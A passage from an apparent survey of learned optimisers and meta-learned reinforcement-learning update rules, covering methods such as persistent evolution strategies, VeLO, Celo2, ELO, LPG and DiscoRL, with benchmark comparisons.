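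This method works if the losses stay within reasonable limits while their derivatives explode. It would not help with the parabola at α = 2.1, where the loss itself reaches about 95 million after 100 steps. The method also needs many inner runs for each outer update. Each pair of runs tests a single direction, so the estimate becomes noisier as the number of meta-parameters grows.

Metz and colleagues (2018) combined two gradient estimates, one from evolution strategies and one from backpropagation through the same perturbed runs, and weighted each by the inverse of its variance. Early in meta-training, the backpropagation estimate had a variance about five orders of magnitude lower than the evolution strategies estimate. Later its variance was about twenty orders of magnitude higher, so the weighting shifted almost entirely to evolution strategies. The combination worked better than either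 estimate alone. They also gradually lengthened the unrolls from 50 steps to 10,000. Fixed unrolls of 10 or 100 steps gave poor results, and fixed unrolls of 1,000 steps gave erratic ones.

Some later work avoids differentiating through unrolls. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies for most of the learned algorithms they studied, citing earlier evidence that evolution often produces better algorithms than meta-gradients do.

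### Carrying perturbations from one segment to the next

A run of 1,000 steps for every outer update is slow, but applying evolution strategies to short segments brings back the bias. All the perturbed copies start each segment from the same θ, so the comparison leaves out how φ affected the earlier part of the run. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, corrected this with a small change to the algorithm:

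1. Create N copies of the optimisee in pairs. Each copy has its own θ and a running total ξ, which starts at zero.
2. Draw a new ε for each pair. Train one copy for K steps with φ + ε and the other with φ − ε, starting from wherever each copy stopped last time.
3. Add each copy's perturbation, ε or −ε, to its total ξ.
4. Multiply each copy's loss over the segment by ξ/σ². The average over the copies is the meta-gradient.
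5. Update φ and return to step 2 without resetting the copies, until the run ends.

The crucial difference is that the loss is multiplied by ξ, the sum of the perturbations so far, instead of the latest ε. The perturbation in the first segment affects the loss in the third because it changed the θ from which the later segments started. Multiplying by ξ therefore estimates the total effect of φ, which is the sum of its effects through every segment so far.

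Vicol and colleagues compared how much computation and memory these methods need. In the table, T is the length of the full run, and a "state" is one copy of θ plus anything else the optimiser stores.

| Method | Inner steps per outer update | Storage | Truncation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, full run | T, forwards and backwards | T states | no |
| Backpropagation, segments | K, forwards and backwards | K states | yes |
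| Evolution strategies, full run | N × T, forwards only | N states | no |
| Evolution strategies, segments | N × K, forwards only | N states | yes |
| Persistent evolution strategies | N × K, forwards only | N states and N running totals | no |

In one test, the method trained a learned optimiser on runs of 1,000 steps split into segments of 4 steps, which allows 250 outer updates per run. It reached lower losses than ordinary evolution strategies on the same segments, and its results varied less between random starting values of φ.

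The estimate is unbiased only in the sense that its average equals the gradient of the smoothed loss, which matches the gradient of the original loss if that loss is quadratic. It can still be noisy. In a small language-modelling test, the variance fell at first as the researchers divided a sequence into more segments, then rose in proportion to the number of segments. Because φ changes during the run, each copy's θ partly results from older versions of the rule, which introduces error. Small outer steps reduce this error but slow down meta-training.

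### Building stability into the rule

A learned optimiser can still diverge in runs longer than those it was trained on, even when its meta-gradient is estimated more accurately. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2022) addressed this by changing the update rule, adding a hand-designed descent step to the learned one.

In one direction with curvature h, let the hand-designed part multiply the gradient by α and the learned part multiply it by p. Each step then multiplies the error by 1 − (α + p)h. The error does not grow as long as

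−α ≤ p ≤ 2/h − α

Without the hand-designed part, any negative p moves θ uphill and the run diverges. With α = 0.1, p can fall to −0.1 before this happens. However, the upper limit on p also drops by 0.1, which leaves the learned part less room for large steps. The hand-designed part also helps meta-training, because unstable inner steps generally make the meta-gradient explode. On a noisy two-dimensional quadratic, a well-chosen α led to a near-optimal rule in under 1,000 outer steps, while poor choices took up to 100 times as long or failed.

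Their optimiser, STAR, starts from an earlier network with 197 weights and has four stabilising features:

- a descent step based on Adam and momentum, which the network can scale up or down but not reverse;
- strong weight decay on φ, which pulls the meta-parameters towards zero to discourage large learned steps;
- division of the learned step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which makes stability depend less on the curvature;
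- a memory made of moving averages, which cannot grow without limit by itself.

Harrison and colleagues meta-trained STAR on runs of 2,000 steps. It remained stable for almost a hundred times as many steps, whereas the same network without the new features diverged beyond 2,000. STAR still needed a suitable amount of weight decay to succeed on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers also acknowledged that a bias towards moving downhill may not be ideal for neural networks, because the argument for it comes from losses with a single valley.

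To control the size of the steps, *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) divides the update for each block of parameters by its root mean square. The network then controls only the direction of the update, and the user sets the step size. This makes the optimiser much easier to train, but brings back some of the hand-tuning that learned optimisers were supposed to remove.

### ELO: resuming from later states and imitating an expert

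Celo2's meta-training used persistent evolution strategies on 50-step segments of runs lasting 100 to 2,000 steps. Every run started from random weights, so meta-training kept repeating the early part of training even after the optimiser handled it well. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with a method called ELO.

After each inner run, ELO saves the state at the step where the loss was lowest, just before progress stalled or reversed. The next run resumes from the saved state with probability 0.8 and otherwise starts afresh. A chain of short runs can therefore reach very late stages of training. In tests, the latest step reached was 5,153 with a resume probability of 0.1 and 91,221 with 0.9. The saved state includes the running totals of the perturbations, so resuming adds no truncation bias.

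An untrained optimiser makes large errors in these late stages, so ELO also uses an expert, a hand-designed optimiser such as AdamW (Adam with weight decay). At each inner step, both the expert and the learned optimiser propose an update, and the optimisee moves to a weighted average of the two resulting positions. The learned optimiser's weight, c, rises steadily from 0 to 1 over meta-training. The outer loss changes with it:

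(1 − c) × imitation loss + c × task loss

The imitation loss weights the difference in direction between the two updates by 0.7 and the difference in their length by 0.3. It is necessary at the start, when c = 0 and the expert alone determines the path, because the task loss then does not depend on φ.

Huang and colleagues removed these components one at a time from an optimiser that updates each parameter separately, and tested the results on a GPT-2 language model with 30 million parameters:

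- Resuming without an expert destabilised meta-training. The meta-gradients became much larger and noisier, and the optimiser did poorly on the language model.
- The expert without resuming stabilised meta-training and improved the results substantially.
- Using both gave the best results, with an advantage over the expert alone that grew later in training.

The best expert depended on the learned optimiser's design. Adam worked best for the optimiser that treats parameters separately, while Muon, a hand-designed method that works on whole weight matrices, worked best for Celo2. Scoring the direction and length of the updates separately also worked better than penalising their squared difference.

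The evidence for frequent resuming is less consistent. On a small image task, the lowest resume probability gave the best result. The researchers chose a probability of 0.8 because it did better on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which was also one of their final test tasks. ELO increased meta-training time by 36% for the simpler optimiser and 24% for Celo2, though the longest run took under seven hours on one GPU. On large image and language tasks, the resulting optimisers beat the versions trained without ELO.

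Imitation changes what the outer loop optimises. The imitation loss still has a weight of one half midway through meta-training and reaches zero only at the last outer step. Until then, it penalises an update that points in a different direction from the expert's, even if the update is better. Li and Malik also began by imitating momentum, but only to initialise their optimiser. In ELO, the choice of expert affected how well the finished optimiser performed, so the expert's influence seems to last. Since the expert alone produced a substantial improvement, part of ELO's success comes from the hand-designed optimisers it imitates.

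## How do learned optimisers compare with hand-designed ones?

Better meta-training has made learned optimisers more stable, but people will only use one if it beats the optimiser they already have. Hand-designed optimisers have also improved since 2016, and the result of any comparison depends heavily on how carefully researchers tune them.

### The hand-designed competition

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

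m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam then moves the parameter by −αm/√v, apart from a correction in the first steps and a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v cancels the gradient's scale, so a parameter with a steady gradient of 0.001 moves as fast as one with a steady gradient of 10. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

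Muon updates a whole weight matrix at a time. It keeps a running average of the gradient, as momentum does, and then rescales the independent components of that average to roughly equal size. For example, a 2 × 2 average with 1 in both diagonal entries and 0.9 in the other two is the sum of a component of size 1.9, in which the two inputs act together, and one of size 0.1, in which they act in opposition. Equalising the two gives a step with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. With steady gradients, Adam would change all four entries by the same amount, which moves the matrix only along the strong component. Adam still updates embeddings (the tables that turn words into numbers) and other parameters outside the hidden layers.

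According to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Muon is about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW for training language models with billions of parameters, and the developers of the Kimi K2 models use it. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) cites two large benchmark studies that rank Muon among the strongest optimisers for training language models.

There is still room for a better rule than Adam. In *Adam symmetry theorem*, Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025) studied Adam on the very simple problem of finding the point with the lowest average squared distance from random data that take two values. They proved that Adam converges to the right answer only if the data are symmetrically distributed. If one value is more common than the other, Adam converges to the wrong point, while plain gradient descent on the same noisy data does not. Larger batches reduce Adam's error.

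### What makes a comparison fair

Each optimiser needs its own tuning. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's, and its loss rose sharply at higher rates, so running it at AdamW's rate would have made it look much worse than it is. Tuning also takes compute, so an optimiser that works on the first run has an advantage over one that needs twenty.

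The time an optimiser takes to compute its updates also matters. Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *PyLO*, timed the training of a language model with 355 million parameters on one GPU, with a small batch. Computing the gradient took 590 milliseconds per step. Adam's update added 20 milliseconds, and the update of VeLO, a large learned optimiser, added 284. A whole step took 43% longer with VeLO than with Adam, so VeLO would have to reach the same loss in 30% fewer steps to match Adam's training time. These figures are for specially written GPU code. With a straightforward implementation, VeLO's update took almost 2.4 seconds. The relative overhead falls as batches grow. It was also smaller when four GPUs shared the work of updating a smaller model, where a step with VeLO took only 13% longer than one with Adam.

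The test tasks should be larger and longer than those in meta-training, because people would use the optimiser on such tasks and because rules that suit short runs often fail in long ones.

The comparison also depends on how much compute meta-training takes. If a learned optimiser saves 10% of the compute in each training run, one that took 4,000 chip-months to meta-train saves that much only after replacing Adam in runs that would have taken 40,000 chip-months. One that took five hours to meta-train makes up for it after replacing Adam in 50 hours of training, not counting the experiments that went into designing it.

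### VeLO

The largest attempt at a general-purpose learned optimiser is *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, November 2022), which was meant to need no tuning. The Google team used about a thousand times as many tasks as in its earlier work.

VeLO runs an LSTM with 512 units for each weight matrix or other block of parameters, and a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units for each single parameter. The LSTM outputs the weights of the tiny network, so all the parameters in a block share an update rule, which can change at every step. This saves computation because most of the work is done once per block, and a model has far fewer blocks than parameters. The LSTM's inputs include running averages of the gradients, the training loss, and the fraction of the planned run that is complete.

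The team generated each task by drawing a type of model, a dataset and an architecture at random, and sometimes altered the task, for example by lowering the numerical precision. For each outer update they ran whole training runs, used the training loss at the end of each run as the outer loss, and estimated the meta-gradient with evolution strategies. Meta-training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips), or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. Moudgil and colleagues estimated that this was about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

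Metz and colleagues then tested VeLO on 83 small tasks similar to those in meta-training. With no tuning, it reached a lower training loss on every task than Adam with a tuned learning rate. On about half of the tasks, Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to match it. They also compared VeLO with a more flexible version of Adam, whose settings they chose for each task from 1,000 trials. A single run of VeLO did better on more than 85% of the tasks.

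They were also open about where it failed:

- VeLO fell behind tuned optimisers on models with more than about 500 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion, it did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimiser that used a quarter of the batch size.
- Its relative performance declined as runs approached 200,000 steps, the longest in its meta-training. In one run of that length, even its absolute performance got worse.
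- On a language model with 100 million parameters, many runs diverged until the team added weight decay, which introduced a setting to tune.
- It did worse than Adam at training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. In one version of the task, the robot only learned to stand still.

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk and colleagues independently tested VeLO on four tasks from an industry benchmark and disputed three of the claims made for it. They found that VeLO has a critical setting, the planned number of steps, that needs tuning for each problem. It also did not reliably find better solutions than competing optimisers or reduce the training loss faster. They had left the competing optimisers at their default settings, so tuning those would probably have made VeLO look even worse by comparison.

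In more recent tests, VeLO has a small advantage on models of moderate size. Janson and colleagues compared it with a tuned Adam whose learning rate fell gradually over the run. VeLO reached a loss of 2.89 on the language model with 355 million parameters, against 2.91 for Adam, and about 78.4% accuracy on an image task, against 77.2%. These gains are far short of the fourfold speed-up, which was measured on much smaller tasks that resembled VeLO's meta-training, against a version of Adam with only its learning rate tuned.

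### Celo2 and ELO

Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 for 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks. In each, a small network classifies digits, clothes, house numbers or everyday objects in images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. Celo2 computes each parameter's update with a network that has two hidden layers of eight units; larger networks generalised slightly worse. It then passes the update through Muon's equalising step and, like Muon, uses Adam for the embeddings. The user has to choose a learning-rate schedule.

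Celo2 transferred well beyond its meta-training tasks. It reached lower losses than both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW on language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the largest about a million times the size of the meta-training tasks. On an image task of 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as the longest meta-training run, it matched VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps. It also matched AdamW at learning Atari games, where VeLO stagnated.

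Much of this success may come from Muon. On the model with 124 million parameters, the team compared Muon with a version of Celo2 that differed from it only in what went into the equalising step: a learned update in Celo2, and momentum in Muon. These were the final validation losses:

| Optimiser | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Celo2, default scaling | 3.3679 |
| Muon | 3.3564 |
| Celo2, with Muon's scaling | 3.3559 |

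Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, but by the end the learned part lowered it by only 0.0005. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next word or piece of a word, so a reduction of 0.0005 corresponds to probabilities about 0.05% higher. Celo2 also needs more memory than Adam, storing about five numbers per parameter, including the parameter itself, compared with Adam's three. The equalising step makes it take about 1.3 times as long.

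ELO, the method that resumes from late training states and imitates a hand-designed expert, gives a clearer advantage over AdamW. Huang and colleagues used it to meta-train Celo2 and a simpler optimiser that treats each parameter separately, on the same four tasks. They then trained two image classifiers on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, one a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and the other a vision transformer, which uses the architecture of today's language models. These are the validation accuracies:

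| Optimiser | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, tuned | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Per-parameter optimiser | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Per-parameter optimiser with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The learned optimisers achieved these accuracies with heavier augmentation (more random alterations of the training images). They tended to overfit with the augmentation that suited AdamW. An optimiser that lowers the training loss faster may therefore improve performance on new images only if other parts of the training change too.

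In language modelling, Celo2 with ELO reached a lower validation loss than AdamW at all three model sizes. It also beat Muon at 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion, the size closest to practical use. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers generalise less well across sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They blame the tiny meta-training tasks and think larger ones would help, although nobody has yet tried this with ELO. Celo2, ELO and the timing study share several researchers, so replication by another group would be valuable.

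### From 160 steps to 100,000

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, October 2026) describes an optimiser that extends its meta-training even further. It stores averages of past gradients over separate periods. The first slot holds the latest gradient, the next holds an average of up to two earlier ones, and the following slots hold averages of up to 4, 8, 16 and 32. For each group of up to 256 parameters, a network with 37,389 weights sets each average's share of the step. The shares are never negative and add up to one. The network then scales the whole step by a factor between 0 and 2.

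The optimiser was meta-trained on four networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters each, in runs of 160 steps, which took 0.87 GPU-hours. It then trained a small language model, BERT-Tiny, for 100,000 steps without diverging. The restricted form of the rule probably helps, because every step is a weighted average of real gradients. By contrast, Janson and colleagues found that another learned optimiser, meta-trained on runs of 1,000 steps, diverged after 65,000 steps.

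Whether it beats Adam depends on which parameters it updates. Lower validation losses are better:

| Parameters updated by the learned optimiser | BERT-Tiny | GPT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| None (Adam alone) | 3.810 | 4.268 |
| All except embeddings and output layer | 3.463 | 4.250 |
| All | 3.889 | 4.299 |

The learned optimiser did best when Adam trained the embeddings and the output layer, which hold roughly nine tenths of the parameters in models this small (two layers of width 128). When the learned optimiser trained everything, it did worse than Adam on both models. Its gain on BERT-Tiny also depended on using a long history of gradients. With only the 63 most recent gradients, its loss was 3.824, slightly worse than Adam's, which ranged from 3.810 to 3.815 across the paired runs.

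Choi and colleagues wanted to test optimisers as a user would find them, so they ran Adam at its default settings on every task, without a learning-rate schedule. The results therefore can't show whether their learned optimiser would beat a tuned Adam. On an image task, the learned optimiser reached 31.7% accuracy at the end of training, against 28.0% for Adam and 31.2% for gradient descent with momentum. When they picked the point in training with the lowest validation loss, gradient descent with momentum did better, with 32.5% against the learned optimiser's 31.1%. The learned optimiser did best on seven of nine tasks that involved classifying the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations.

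The learned optimiser also needs more time and memory than Adam. When it updated the whole model, a training step took 1.1 times as long as with Adam on BERT-Tiny and 2.3 times as long on GPT-Tiny. Its stored gradients took up more than eight times as much memory as Adam's running averages.

### Use in large models

Leading models show no sign of having been trained with learned optimisers. Dereich and colleagues list the optimisers used to train 28 high-scoring language models, and every disclosed one is a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. Some developers don't disclose their optimiser, so the list doesn't rule out private use of learned ones. Janson and colleagues write that even VeLO is seldom used, and attribute this to its slow updates and the lack of a version for PyTorch, the most popular framework for neural networks. Their software addresses both problems.

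The small gains are probably a greater obstacle. A company that spends months training one large model has good reason to tune AdamW or Muon carefully, and would take a serious risk by adopting a learned rule that might become unstable at a size nobody has tested. Muon's advantage over AdamW is also much larger than any that a learned optimiser has shown over Muon.

### What trained optimisers compute

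Researchers can't tell what a learned optimiser does from its meta-parameters, so they have to observe it running. Maheswaranathan and colleagues reported in 2021 that learned optimisers had acquired several techniques that people already used, including momentum, gradient clipping and learning-rate schedules.

VeLO shows similar behaviour on a larger scale. When Metz and colleagues measured its step sizes on three models, the steps often grew at the start of a run and shrank towards the end. Engineers build this pattern into learning-rate schedules by hand, but VeLO learned it entirely through meta-training. Its step sizes also differed by up to a factor of a million between blocks of parameters, and the hand-designed optimisers they examined did not show differences that large.

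VeLO's schedule depends on the planned length of the run. Because meta-training rewarded only the final loss, the loss can stay flat or even rise in the middle of a run, then drop steeply just before the planned end. This makes it hard to continue training afterwards. A test on 620 tasks compared five ways of reaching the same total number of steps, and letting VeLO run past its planned end gave the worst result in 52% of cases.

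The optimiser of Choi and colleagues seems to have learned a flexible kind of momentum. The weight it gives to recent and older gradients changes during a run and differs between parts of the model. In one experiment, they used it to train a network for 32 steps, then continued with either Adam or the learned optimiser. The training loss ended at 0.30 with Adam and 0.25 with the learned optimiser, so the learned optimiser's advantage did not come only from a better start.

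### Optimisers written as programs

An outer loop can also search for a short program instead of the weights of a network. The best-known result is Lion, which researchers at Google published in 2023. They used an evolutionary search that repeatedly altered the code of an optimiser and kept the versions that trained models best. Leaving out weight decay, Lion's step is

θ' = θ − α × sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g)

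where m is a running average of past gradients. Every parameter moves by exactly α, up or down. Lion needs one running average where Adam needs two, and its update takes hardly any time. Anyone can read the formula and see what it will do in an unfamiliar case, which is impossible with the more than a million weights in VeLO. The price is that the formula is fixed, and the user still has to tune α and choose a schedule.

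*Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model rewrite the optimiser's code during training. In its system, OPAL, an AI agent writes one program that measures how training is going and another that computes the updates, and it can revise both at any time. OPAL has no outer loop of its own. The agent's knowledge of optimisation comes from the language model's earlier training, and the agent keeps nothing from one run to the next.

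Many of the agent's changes would be familiar to an engineer. In several runs, it replaced AdamW with Muon for the main weight matrices and gave different parts of the model their own schedules. In one test, the researchers secretly inserted four stretches of random images and labels into the training data. The first two lowered accuracy by 50 and 66 percentage points. By then the agent had begun writing a filter to hold back batches with unusually high losses. The third stretch lowered accuracy by 12 points, and the fourth had no effect on it.

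OPAL helps most where nobody has tuned the optimiser. On a small Amharic language model, the standard recipe scored 83.48 (lower is better), and OPAL, starting from that recipe, scored 81.11. Tuning the standard recipe's learning rate gave 80.89, which is better than OPAL's first result but takes several training runs. Starting from the tuned recipe, OPAL reached 80.73. Its gains were also smaller on a short language-modelling benchmark for which many people had already refined the recipe.

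The agent is cheap compared with the training it supervises. In one image-generation run, about 100 decisions cost $6.42, and the GPUs cost roughly another $510. If training continues while the agent makes its decisions, the run takes 1% to 14% longer. But Bai and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once, and results are harder to reproduce when the optimiser rewrites itself differently each time.

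## Can the update rule of reinforcement learning be learned too?

A learned optimiser turns the gradient of a loss into a step. In reinforcement learning, designers also have to define the loss, because nobody tells the agent what it should have done. They usually derive it from value functions and prediction errors, which supply targets that the agent moves its outputs towards. Since 2020, researchers have trained networks to produce these targets instead.

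Suppose an agent walks from state A to state B and then to a goal that gives a reward of 1. The value estimates V(A) and V(B) start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each update moves a value halfway to a hand-designed target, r + γV(s'). After the first walk, V(B) is 0.5 but V(A) is still 0, because its target was 0.9 times the old V(B). After the second, V(B) is 0.75 and V(A) is 0.225. Using one estimate in the target for another is called bootstrapping, and it spreads the effect of the reward back one state at a time. An actor-critic method also uses the prediction error to update the policy, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected.

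A learned rule can replace some or all of these formulas. The agent still learns through an explicit rule that changes its weights, rather than through the activity of a recurrent network.

### Learned Policy Gradient

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) tested whether an outer loop could find its own substitute for value functions. The agent produces a policy and, for each state, a prediction vector y of 30 numbers that add up to 1. Nobody specifies what y should predict.

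The update rule, Learned Policy Gradient or LPG, is an LSTM that runs backwards over 20 time steps of experience, so later events can affect the targets for earlier ones. At each step it receives:

- the reward, the discount factor and whether the episode has ended;
- the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action;
- the prediction vectors for the current state and the next one.

It outputs a number π̂ and a target vector ŷ. The agent then changes its parameters in the direction

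π̂ ∇log π(a|s) − c ∇D(y(s), ŷ)

The first term makes the chosen action more likely if π̂ is positive and less likely if it is negative. This term would be the ordinary actor-critic update if π̂ were replaced by the prediction error δ. The second term moves y towards its target. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and c is a weight. The rule receives neither the observation nor the identity of the action, so it works in environments with any kind of observation and any number of actions.

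Meta-training is difficult because y has no effect on behaviour at first. A useful ŷ improves the return only once the rule has also learned to use y when it computes π̂. The outer loop ran several agent updates, then differentiated the agents' return through them. To keep this stable, the team penalised large targets and adjusted the agent's learning rate separately for each environment.

The training environments were 15 toy worlds. In some, the agent collected objects on a grid; in others, its first action determined a reward that came only at the end. LPG outperformed A2C, a standard actor-critic method, in most of them. A version of LPG with an ordinary value function in place of y did much worse.

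The prediction vectors encoded state values, although the outer loop was not explicitly trained to produce them. A small network could recover the true value of a state from y almost as accurately as from a value learned by temporal differences. It could also recover values for lower discount factors, which a single number per state could not provide.

Oh and colleagues then used LPG to train agents on Atari video games, after choosing its settings by hand as they would for any other algorithm. The agents outperformed humans on 14 games, but LPG still performed worse than A2C overall. Meta-training on more toy worlds let it beat humans on more games, and the worlds with delayed rewards helped most.

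### Discovered Policy Optimisation

A narrower search can start from an algorithm that already works, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular hand-designed method that limits how far each update changes the policy. PPO uses the advantage A, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, and the ratio ρ of the action's new probability to its old one. It makes good actions more likely, but stops raising their probability once ρ leaves a narrow band around 1.

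*Mirror Learning* (2022) describes a family of such algorithms, which maximise the average advantage minus a penalty for changing the policy. The penalty must never be negative, and its value and gradient must be zero where the policy has not changed. Under these conditions, an exact update never lowers the return, and the policy converges to an optimal one. Real agents estimate the advantage from samples and take a few gradient steps, so for them the guarantee holds only approximately.

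Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, trained a network with 128 hidden units to compute the penalty from ρ and A. They built the conditions into the network, started it close to PPO's own penalty and meta-trained it with evolution strategies. They trained it for two days on four GPUs, using one simulated four-legged robot as the task, and the resulting rule beat PPO on most of the other robots they tried. A version trained from scratch did much worse.

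The penalty depends on only two quantities, so the researchers could plot it and then write down a formula with the same main features:

penalty = max(0, x − k tanh(x/k))

When an action's advantage A is zero or positive, x = (ρ − 1)A and k = 2. When A is negative, x = A log ρ and k = 0.6.

By the time an action's probability has doubled, PPO would normally have stopped pushing it up. The new formula still pushes with 79% of the initial strength if the advantage is 1, but with only 7% if the advantage is 4. Lu and colleagues suggest that the weaker push helps because extreme advantages may come from errors in the value estimates. With an advantage of −1, the formula lowers the action's probability to about 56% of its old level and pushes it back up if it falls further, so the agent keeps trying actions that currently look poor.

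The formula takes two lines of code and performed as well as the network. This shows that people can learn something from a learned rule and use it without the rule, at least when the rule has few inputs. Lu and colleagues warn that the result may depend on details of the PPO program they built on.

### DiscoRL

A Google DeepMind team that included several people who had worked on LPG returned to the wider search in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). Their method, DiscoRL, differs from LPG mainly in scale and in how much each agent predicts. The outer loop trains a large population of agents, each in its own environment, and all of them use the same meta-network as their update rule.

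*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* article, lists five outputs of each agent:

| Output | What it represents |
|---|---|
| π(s) | the policy |
| y(s) | predictions about the state, with no preset meaning |
| z(s, a) | predictions about each action, with no preset meaning |
| q(s, a) | an ordinary estimate of the return after each action |
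| p(s, a) | an auxiliary prediction of the policy |

The meta-network, again built around an LSTM that runs backwards, takes in these outputs over a short stretch of experience, along with the rewards and the ends of episodes. It returns targets for the first three outputs. The agent then minimises

D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux

where D again measures the difference between distributions. The last term trains q and p, whose meanings the designers fixed. DiscoRL has therefore not abandoned value functions; it adds predictions of its own to them. LPG produced one number for the chosen action, whereas DiscoRL gives the agent a complete target policy.

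For one agent, the meta-gradient is a product of two derivatives:

(∇_φ θ)(∇_θ J)

The meta-gradient is a product of two factors. The first describes how the meta-parameters φ changed the agent's parameters θ, and the second describes how θ affects the expected return J. DiscoRL computes the first by backpropagating through a limited window of updates, so it still truncates the unroll. Averaging the meta-gradient over the population of agents favours changes to the rule that help many of them.

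The first rule, Disco57, was learned from 57 Atari games. New agents trained with it reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games, higher than with any earlier published rule. The interquartile mean drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Atari scores are normally scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. Because the agents were tested on the same games the rule was learned from, this result alone can't show that the rule is general.

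Better evidence comes from benchmarks that were not used in meta-training. Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on the survival game Crafter. On NetHack, a very complex dungeon game, it would have placed third in a 2021 competition without the special rewards that people often design for the game.

Adding ProcGen and the 30 three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30 to the Atari games produced a second rule, Disco103. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark. The fairest comparison is on tasks that neither rule was trained on, where Disco103 reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero, a leading hand-designed system, on the puzzle game Sokoban. As with LPG, a wider range of training environments gave a better rule, but Disco103 was also trained with more compute, which may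 explain part of the gain.

The best version of Disco57 needed about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to three ordinary training runs on each. The two searches used these resources:

| Rule | Agents | TPUv3 cores | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 128 | 1,024 | 64 |
| Disco103 | 206 | 2,048 | 60 |

The search for Disco103 took about 170 core-months. That is a small fraction of the 4,000 chip-months used for VeLO, the large learned optimiser, but still far more than most research groups have available.

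Oh and colleagues also examined what the free predictions represented. They often spiked shortly before important events, such as large rewards, and carried information about how random the policy would soon be. They also depended on different parts of the image than the policy and the value estimate did. When the researchers disturbed a later prediction, the current targets changed, so the meta-network had learned a form of bootstrapping. LPG's predictions mostly encoded values, whereas the free predictions seem to add information that values lack. Nobody has yet explained what each of them means.

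People still designed much of DiscoRL, including the form of the loss, the agent's architecture and the outer loop. The main evidence comes from games with a fixed list of actions, so it is unclear how well DiscoRL would work for robots, whose movements vary continuously.

### Further tests of DiscoRL

The team released Disco103, so others could test it under different conditions. Gaspard (2026) also ran a small version of DiscoRL's search from scratch in *GREMLIN*. The search used sixteen training games, in which random neural networks determined what happened after each action and what earned a reward. Meta-training used 225 million steps, compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57.

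The resulting rule beat the untrained one on all 26 games in the study. On new games of the same random kind, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, a hand-designed method from 2015 that learns action values by bootstrapping. It did less well on six tasks designed by people. These are the average returns of five agents after 4 million steps, with higher numbers better:

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
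|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on only two tasks, but the conditions were very different from those of its meta-training. DiscoRL's agents had large image-processing networks and trained for 20 to 200 million steps, while Gaspard's agents were small networks that received the contents of the game's memory as a list of numbers. Like a learned optimiser, Disco103 seems to lose much of its advantage when conditions are far from those it was meta-trained in.

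Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, studied the recurrent state in which the update rule Disco103 keeps a record of past learning throughout an agent's life. In Catch, a simple game with a paddle and a ball, Disco103 worked well when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the state to zero after every update, it worked only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. The state therefore seems to help Disco103 work with very small rewards.

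Luo also reversed the effects of the actions in Catch partway through training. Disco103 recovered faster than DQN in the first comparison, but DQN did slightly better when both methods could store the same amount of past experience. Disco103's apparent advantage therefore came from the stored data rather than a more adaptable rule.

In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained agents to play a cooperative cooking game. Agents trained with Disco103 worked better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with a version of PPO, although the PPO agents scored higher with their usual partners.

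### Choosing an outer loop

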